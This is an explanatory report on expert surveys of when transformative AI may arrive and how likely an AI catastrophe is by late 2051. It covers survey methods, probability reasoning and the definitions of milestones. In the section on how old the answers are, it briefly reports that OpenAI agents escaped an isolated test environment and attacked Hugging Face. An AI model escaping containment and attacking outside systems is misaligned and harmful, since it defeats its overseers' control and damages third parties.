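# Surveying experts on transformative AI within 25 years and on low-probability AI risks

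## The question and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists expert surveys on the arrival of human-level machines going back to 2009. Some of these surveys also cover the chance that such machines lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts introduces the latest round, which 1,580 people answered, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

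Someone planning for the next 25 years wants this kind of survey to estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives by late 2051 and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by then.

### Why ask experts at all

Researchers can estimate the probability of some hazards by counting past events. Geologists, for example, can date past supervolcanic eruptions and convert the average gap between them into an annual probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), who reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, call this the frequentist notion of probability, which is based on how often something has happened. When an event has no precedent, researchers sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. For instance, they might assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law and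 use it to estimate the chance of an attack far deadlier than any so far.

Transformative AI offers neither kind of record, because it has not happened before and there is no series of smaller AI transformations from which to project a large one. Forecasters therefore have to rely on subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. On the Bayesian account, a person starts with a prior belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because the evidence soon outweighs it. Evidence on existential risk is sparse, as Beard and colleagues point out, so the prior still strongly affects the estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave a subjective estimate of this risk in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence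 Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate".

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives two answers to the fair objection that a number nobody knows how to estimate is not worth collecting. The first is that policy already rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that rushes a technology instead of regulating it, for example, has bet on the size of the benefits and the harms. The second is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses from researchers can refute that. The second answer requires only that researchers report their beliefs honestly, while the first requires that they guess better than whoever would otherwise make the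 bet. That is plausible but hard to show, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's record.

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2036. It limited its AI programme to work that might help that transition go well, according to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, would rather planners spent less time on precise probabilities. They note that defence planners pick plausible and consequential scenarios to prepare for, without waiting for consensus on how likely a war is. But deciding which scenarios are plausible still requires a judgement about probability, though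 a coarser one.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such judgements from people with relevant knowledge when data are lacking. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" and warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure and calls elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

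The AI surveys vary considerably in how well they meet Morgan's standard. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI spend about 15 minutes on it, working alone. Research groups at MIT convened a panel of 272 experts who went through three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning and revising their answers each time, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). More deliberation does not show whether participants are experts in the relevant subject. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) treats the existence of real experts on a topic as something to establish first. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents know AI research but may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI.

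### Reading the answers

Suppose five experts give the chance of some event as 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. If the highest answer rises from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 22% but the median stays at 5%. Both are valid, but they describe different things, so a reader should want both when answers are this lopsided.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers falls. The median is the 50% quantile. In the example, the 25% quantile is 2% and the 75% quantile is 12%, so the middle half of this small group lies between 2% and 12%. Real answers have the same lopsided shape. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power were 1%, 10% and 25%.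 The mean was about 18%, well above the median.

Quantiles can also describe one person's beliefs about a date. An expert who gives a 10% chance that some machine will exist by 2032, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090 has stated three quantiles of a probability distribution over years. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) treats such a distribution as what an elicitation should produce, because a single best guess doesn't show how unsure the expert is.

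Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p / (1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19; 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Odds and probability are nearly equal when the probability is small, and the difference increases as the probability grows.

### What would have to arrive

Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered this definition pictured something much smaller, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is so common. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. According to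 *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers also apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This report is concerned with the larger sense.

A respondent cannot easily put a date on "comparable to the industrial revolution", so surveys substitute something more specific. Grace and colleagues use two substitutes:

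- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Every job is made of tasks, so full automation would seem to arrive with HLMI or soon after. Respondents nonetheless expected it to come decades later.

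Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. HLMI and full automation of labour both belong to the capability stage. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, but the wording of the question rules that out. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage. If adoption is slow, machines might meet the HLMI definition years before anything like an industrial revolution follows. AI that still fails at some tasks could also transform the economy before HLMI arrives, by doing most of the others. An HLMI date is therefore a somewhat loose proxy for when transformative AI will arrive.

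### Why 25 years

The horizon is the period within which an event must happen to count. Twenty-five years suits people whose commitments last about that long. A researcher who is 35 in late 2026 will be 60 in late 2051, with most of their career behind them. A power station or transmission line approved today will probably still be running then. Survey designers have mostly chosen other periods. Grace and colleagues usually asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years. One exception is an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which used 25 years as the boundary of an answer bracket (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026).

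The 25-year period runs from late 2026 to late 2051. Giving the end date is safer than writing "within 25 years", because the year that phrase refers to depends on when it was written, and in 2016 it meant 2041.

### Three questions that people run together

The arrival question is whether transformative AI exists by the deadline. The conditional question is whether it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive. The deadline question is whether AI causes a catastrophe by the deadline, and this is the one a planner usually cares about. Writing T for the deadline, probability theory links them:

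P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T given arrival by T) + P(catastrophe by T without arrival by T)

The last term covers catastrophes from weaker AI, in futures where the transformative kind has not appeared by T.

An expert might think transformative AI is 60% likely to arrive by late 2051, with a 10% chance of catastrophe by that date if it arrives and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The first case adds 6 percentage points to the overall risk and the second adds 0.4, for a total of 6.4%. The 10% figure correctly answers the conditional question, but reporting it as the expert's estimate of the overall risk by 2051 would overstate that estimate by more than half.

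How much the weaker-AI term matters depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The AI Impacts questions concern human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and it is hard to imagine AI of modest ability causing either. The MIT panel used a far lower threshold: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Less capable systems could cause harm on that scale, and the panel judged many such harms more than 10% likely by 2030. Under that definition, the weaker-AI term could supply most of the formula's total.

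The conditional probability also has a deadline. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. That question sets no deadline, so the answers cannot go straight into the formula. If HLMI arrives in 2049, only two years remain for a catastrophe to happen by 2051, which is a reason for a lower estimate. But early arrival also leaves less time to solve safety problems beforehand, which is a reason for a higher one. Which effect is larger is a matter of judgement. The survey's other extinction questions do not assume that HLMI arrives, but they set either no deadline or one of 100 years.

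Splitting a question into steps does not make the answer objective. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The product rule does provide a check on consistency. Someone who gives arrival a 5% chance and catastrophe by the same date a 10% chance must either believe that weaker AI accounts for at least half of the danger or change one of the numbers.

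### Which of these probabilities is small

Judging by recent survey answers, the arrival of transformative AI within 25 years is not a low-probability event. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the December 2024 round gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, nine years before the 25-year period ends. Their 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 2098, long after the period ends. But the 2023 respondents gave even that milestone a 10% chance by 2037, which is hardly a chance a planner can ignore.

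Catastrophe is harder to classify. A tail risk is a harmful outcome that is unlikely but very large if it happens. The label fits the views of the quarter of researchers who answered 1% or less, but not those of the quarter who answered 25% or more. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet recently asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050, which is close to the 25-year question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a further group said too little is known to give any estimate. A survey on this subject therefore has to work for people whose answers range from one in a million to one in two, and a question format that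 suits one end of that range may distort answers at the other.

A usable estimate for late 2051 requires several steps in order. The first is to review existing surveys, which show how much of the question others have already answered. The second is to define the event and its deadline precisely enough that two observers in 2051 would agree on whether it had happened. Only then can anyone say who counts as an expert on it. The next step is to elicit the experts' estimates, and the wording of the questions alone can shift a small probability by orders of magnitude. The answers must then be combined into one estimate, which needs checking against events and other forecasters before anyone uses it to decide how much expert effort the risk deserves.

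## Reading the existing surveys for a 25-year estimate

The large surveys of AI researchers have not included a question about the chance that transformative AI arrives, or causes a catastrophe, by late 2051, so a 25-year estimate has to be interpolated from the answers they did collect. This works tolerably well for arrival, but for catastrophe it mostly gives upper limits.

### The AI Impacts survey of December 2024

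AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

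In this round, the forecasts reached 50% probability in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Estimating the probability of either by 2051 also requires the rest of the forecast curve.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how such a curve is built. Each respondent supplies pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a continuous probability distribution to each person's pairs, then combines the distributions into one curve for the group. Respondents who are given fixed periods estimate probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Counted from December 2024, these periods end in 2034, 2044 and 2074, so any value for 2051 is an interpolation.

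A simple rule comes close to the published figures. Suppose that in every year before the event happens, it has the same chance of happening. If it has a 50% chance of happening within m years, its chance of happening within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

We can test the rule on the 2023 round, in which Grace and colleagues reported a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI, 24 years away at the time. The rule implies a 10% chance after 3.6 years, in 2027, which matches the 10% date they reported. For all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, 93 years away. The rule implies a 10% chance after 14 years, in 2037, which also matches.

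Late 2051 is 27 years after December 2024. The 50% date for HLMI is 18 years away, so the rule gives about a 65% chance of HLMI by late 2051. The 50% date for all occupations is 74 years away, so the rule gives about 22%.

The 22% estimate is safer than the 65% because it falls between the 10% and 50% dates, where the rule did well in 2023. The 65% estimate lies beyond the 50% date, where the real curve probably flattens faster than the rule assumes. The group's curve combines people who expect HLMI soon with people who expect it in a century or more, and after the early dates, most of the remaining probability comes from people who expect a long wait. The 65% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

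The gap between 22% and 65% makes it hard to give a single number. AI Impacts assigns its questions to respondents at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and question form may account for part of it.

Both readings also depend on the 2023 survey's instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. A world war or an effective global ban would break that assumption. Someone who sees a 15% chance of a disruption large enough to delay HLMI past 2051 should lower the 65% to about 55%.

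HLMI is also only a capability, and its social effects may lag. In the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would have increased dramatically two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance for 30 years after. If HLMI arrived in 2042, nine years would remain before the deadline in late 2051. These answers don't establish whether a transformation by then would be likely, because respondents did not say how the probability rises between year two and year 30.

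### What the extinction answers allow

The mean answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 18.3% in December 2024, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Grace's team also asked two variants of the question, and the 1,489 answers across all three versions averaged 18.2%. The Czech site SMARTmania reports the same results, rounded, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

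The doubling of the median looks more dramatic than it is. Portfolio reports that 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%. If a couple of dozen respondents had given lower answers, the median would have dropped to the next lowest answer, which might well have been 5% because people favour round numbers. A real rise in concern is quite possible, but the medians alone are weak evidence of its size.

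The general question has no deadline, so each person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by late 2051 should be no higher than their answer to that question. The same then holds for the group's median and mean. The survey therefore implies a median of at most 10% and a mean of at most about 18% for late 2051.

How far the answer falls below those limits depends heavily on when HLMI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, that it causes catastrophe either at once or never, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% whenever it arrives. A 65% chance of arrival by late 2051 then gives a 6.5% chance of catastrophe by that date. Using the 22% figure for all occupations instead gives 2.2%. The two milestones sound similar, but the estimates differ by a factor of about three even though both assume the same risk on arrival.

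One variant of the extinction question sets a deadline of 100 years, but this hardly lowers the upper limit on a 25-year estimate. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median for every variant was either 5% or 10%. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may pay little attention to the deadline when they pick a number. The second possibility is a reason not to scale the answers down mechanically to 25 years.

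The survey also has a risk question with almost the right horizon, but it asks about concern rather than probability. In 2024, Grace's team asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, through 2054. Among respondents, 46% said powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 83% said the same of AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes. We can't infer probabilities from these shares, because a person can be extremely concerned about a 1% chance of losing everything.

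Portfolio compares them with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because many people who would put the chance of disaster at 10% may still worry more about something that is already happening.

### How the dates have moved since 2012

The oldest poll worth comparing dates from 2012 and 2013. Its median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

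The first AI Impacts survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the second ran from June to August 2022 among authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, calculated a 50% date of 2059 from its 738 responses, which the team later gave as 2060. The date was 2047 in the October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents and 2042 in the 2024 round.

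The forecast wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, mostly because six years had passed. Opinion shifted mainly between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved at least 12 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds. Grace's team also expanded the survey from two venues to six, so some of the shift could reflect who was answering.

When the 2012–13 poll is included, the surveys no longer show a date that only gets closer. Its respondents named roughly the same years as those surveyed in 2024, while respondents to an AI Impacts survey in between named much later ones. Because the samples differ, the agreement doesn't confirm 2042, but the results do suggest that the choice of respondents can matter as much as the date of the survey.

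Opinion on extreme harm has changed less. In 2016 the team asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and it was 5% again in 2023. The five medians from 2016 add up to 80%, because medians taken separately for each outcome need not sum to 100% even if every respondent's answers do. They therefore don't represent one typical person's forecast.

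### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, more than a year after AI Impacts collected its latest answers.

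The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) for its panellists as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is an easier target than HLMI, which includes physical work and must cost less than human workers.

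The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about 40% by 2050, and extending the date to late 2051 adds only about a percentage point. The 40% is approximate because the product of two medians is not exactly the median of the products. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047, so their estimate for late 2051 is somewhat above 40%. The institute does not give an AGI date for the public.

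The panel's experts therefore give an easier milestone a lower probability by 2051 than the AI Impacts respondents give a harder one, even though the panel answered later. This may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. The form of the question may also matter, because panellists were predicting a majority verdict, which can take years to form. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, while others thought it was years away.

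Predictions of a panel's verdict are easy to misreport. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to one. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the institute's report had presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. A predicted vote share and a probability can differ widely. If every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario, they would give it no chance of winning a majority. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a panel vote.

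Another question from the same round is more useful for transformative AI in this report's sense. Panellists forecast where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is an example of level 8, a "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together therefore correspond fairly well to a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

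Experts on average gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, or 35% together. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%, and the public was more conservative. Any transformation that happens by 2040 will also have happened by 2051, so 35% is a lower limit for the experts' estimate at the 25-year deadline. This is probably the best single figure in the surveys for the arrival of transformative AI, because it concerns the social change itself and requires no assumption about how quickly change follows a capability.

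It is also hard to reconcile with the AGI answers, which imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2040. Some experts may expect AI to reshape society before it can match a top professional at nearly everything. The comparison is also between a mean and medians, and a minority with very high answers raises a mean more than a median.

The institute reports no forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe from this round. It did ask about the overall effect of AI on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. These answers don't measure the risk of catastrophe, because someone who expects a good outcome may still see a 10% chance of a terrible one.

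An earlier tournament by the institute did cover extinction. According to IDM, its forecast was a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. By the same reasoning as before, that figure is an upper limit for 2051. It is lower than the AI Impacts median, but the AI Impacts question also includes futures in which people survive and permanently lose control.

### Small and self-selected samples

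Svenska Dagbladet's November 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts has the catastrophe question closest to a 25-year estimate. Its deadline is 2050, less than two years before the 25-year window ends in late 2051.

Omni, a Swedish news service, gives no median for its poll. The highest answers, 60–80%, came from three professors at the same university, who may well have influenced one another. Omni gives no figures for the answers that called the risk low, and any median would leave out the people who declined to estimate it. The poll is decent evidence that informed people in the Nordic countries disagree enormously about the risk by 2050, but it can't show what a typical one of them believes.

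Leaders in AI safety gave much higher probabilities than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, answered a survey about risk and timelines. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

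These respondents have thought about the subject for far longer than most AI researchers. They also tend to have chosen their work because they already believed the risk was large, so their median is weak evidence of expert opinion outside the field. The AI Impacts sample has roughly the opposite weakness. In 2023 only 10.3% of its respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or no thought had the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that worried volunteers did not inflate the result. It also means that much of the result comes from people who had barely considered the question before.

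Respondents to the Cybernews poll chose time brackets and did not give probabilities. In total, 66% thought that AGI exists already or will within five years. For superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts across many fields, 12.7% chose more than 25 years. The 66% is not an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2031. If two-thirds of a group think an event is slightly more likely than not by some date, the group's average probability might be only a little over 50%. With only 103 respondents, the shares could also be off by around ten percentage points by chance.

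The MIT panel estimated risks only through 2030 and used its much lower threshold for catastrophe. According to IDM, its experts put 18 of 24 kinds of risk above 10%. Harm that has occurred by 2030 still counts in 2051, so each of those 18 should also be above 10% by 2051, though this is almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction.

### The results side by side

The last column gives the probability by about late 2051. "At least" means the original estimate was for an earlier deadline, and "at most" means it was for a later deadline or had none.

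| Survey and date | Respondents | Question | Answer | By about late 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, Dec 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Above 50%; about 65% with a constant yearly chance |
| AI Impacts survey, Dec 2024 | Same sample | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2098 | Below 50%; about 22% with a constant yearly chance |
| AI Impacts survey, Dec 2024 | Same sample | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Median at most 10%; no exact figure without a deadline |
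| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | Slightly above 50% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Apr–May 2026 | Experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 | About 40% |
| Same panel | Superforecasters | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 | Somewhat above 40% |
| Same panel | Experts | AI at least as important as agriculture by 2040 | 35% (mean) | At least 35% |
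| Same panel | Superforecasters | Same | 31.5% (mean) | At least 31.5% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, Nov 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% | No figure: the deadline fits, but there is no median |
| Summit on Existential Security, Feb 2026 | 59 attendees | AGI | Median 50% date 2033 | Above 50% |
| Same survey | Same sample | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Median at most 25% |
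| Cybernews, Oct 2026 | 103 AI authors | When AGI arrives | 66% say now or within five years | No figure: these are shares of people, not probabilities |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | 272 experts | Catastrophe by 2030, low threshold | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Above 10% for each of the 18; no figure for extinction |

In the broader samples, estimates for the arrival of transformative AI range from about 22% to about 65%, depending mostly on the milestone. A planner who wants one provisional figure could reasonably start at 40% or a little higher, since the panel's experts already give 35% for 2040 and extending the period by 11 years can only raise that. For extinction or a similar loss of control, the surveys put the median AI researcher's estimate at no more than 10% but give no lower limit.

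### How old the answers are

The AI Impacts respondents answered two years ago, before any of the AI results of 2026, and their answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The passage of time also lowers the estimate slightly. The 65% reading covers 27 years, and HLMI did not arrive in the first two, so the constant-chance rule gives 62% for the remaining 25 years.

The events of those two years probably matter more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania recounts. In November, after four of its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the research group METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*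 (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how well it supports that conclusion. The article also describes prominent safety researchers who used to place their worst fears about a decade away and now place them in the next few years. Journalists quote these people because they are alarmed, so their change of mind cannot replace a new survey.

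The panel offers better evidence on how fast experts revise their forecasts, because the same people answered twice. Expert opinion shifted only slightly over nine months of rapid progress, from the summer of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Richter-style scale. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

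Even the panel's spring forecasts soon looked too low. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most groups' forecasts over the preceding 18 months were also too low.

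A repeat of the AI Impacts survey today would probably produce an earlier date for HLMI, though nobody can say how much earlier. If the 50% date moved to 2035, the constant-chance rule would give about an 85% chance of HLMI by late 2051. It is harder to guess how the extinction answers would change. Earlier arrival puts more of the danger within the 25 years, but researchers who have now seen powerful systems at work may also have come to think them more or less dangerous.

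## Defining the event and the deadline

The AI Impacts estimate for late 2051 falls from about 65% to about 22% when the milestone changes from all tasks to all occupations. A planner can't use either number without knowing what respondents took the question to mean. A good question has only one meaning, so two people who expect the same future will give the same answer.

The October 2026 Cybernews poll did not define its event precisely enough. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. More than a fifth of the researchers thought such a system already exists, but Playtech reports that 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. Some of this disagreement is about what current systems can do, but much of it is probably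 about how wide "a wide range" has to be. A forecast date means little when people disagree about whether the event has already happened.

### Four ways to define arrival

HLMI requires machines to be capable of every task, and full automation of labour requires the same for every occupation. Respondents therefore don't have to work out what share of the economy would be enough, and AI that met either definition would certainly be powerful. But a single task that is hard to automate can push back the date, even if machines can already do all the others.

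For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They used lower thresholds than "every task", asking when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans currently do for pay, at the level of a typical human. The median answers for a 50% chance were 10, 25 and 50 years. By these answers, getting from 90% to 99% takes as long as getting to 90%, so a forecast for "every" task depends largely on the last few tasks.

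A 90% bar is therefore closer to what a planner needs, but there is no standard way to count tasks. Answering a customer's email could be one task or five, so the percentage depends on how the respondent counts. Measuring hours of work instead of tasks would fix this. The 2018 questions also covered only what would be feasible, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves define transformative AI as AI that actually replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

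Another option is to ask people about their own jobs, which they know better than the whole economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic in *The AI expectations gap*. More than half of the company's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same of their own jobs. The difference may partly reflect the different work the two groups do, so answers like these describe the economy only if the sample matches the workforce.

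The Forecasting Research Institute has defined transformative AI as having arrived if inflation-adjusted world output in a given year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Growth that fast would double the world economy in five years. Because output is compared with its previous peak, merely recovering from a slump doesn't count. Anyone can check the result against published statistics.

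This definition misses some ways AI could transform the world. If AI raised growth to 8% a year for 25 years, output would increase almost sevenfold without meeting the definition. If AI killed most people soon after it arrived, output would fall, and the definition again wouldn't be met. The definition also doesn't mention AI, so a boom with some other cause would count.

Even careful forecasters give different probabilities under different definitions. After its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the institute asked participants about two definitions, both with a 2070 deadline. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median for the output definition was 3.8%. The experts' medians were 25% for AGI and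 16% for the output definition.

During the tournament itself, a smaller group of superforecasters had estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. Their median was about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The 2050 figure was higher than the larger group's estimate for AGI by 2070. Such a statement from Bostrom would be easy to verify, but it would be a poor proxy for a change in the world.

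### The 56-year gap between all tasks and all occupations

In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for all occupations came 56 years after the one for all tasks. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Respondents expected shorter waits for both in 2024 than in 2016, but the wait for all occupations rose from 2.7 times the wait for all tasks to just over four times.

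One explanation is that people don't think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer drafts and does research, but also takes responsibility for a client, which might not come to mind as a "task". The 2018 conference survey fits this explanation. It asked only about tasks, and its median for 99% of them was 50 years, close to the 45 years that AI Impacts respondents gave in 2016 for HLMI, which was also described in terms of tasks. The 2016 forecast for all occupations was 120 years. But the occupation question also came after several others, so the word "occupation" may not be the cause of the longer forecast.

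Grace and colleagues first asked these respondents when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked each respondent to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable and to estimate when that would happen, before asking about full automation. A respondent who has just put such an occupation, say, 80 years away can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such prompt and may read "every task" as "nearly every task". In the 2018 results, going from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years to the forecast, which suggests how much that reading could matter.

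The preliminary questions seem the most likely explanation for a large part of the gap between the full automation date and the HLMI date, though nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could easily do so by asking a random half of the respondents about full automation without those questions. If that group's date moved close to the HLMI date, the preliminary questions would be the cause. Otherwise, the word "occupation" would be the more likely cause.

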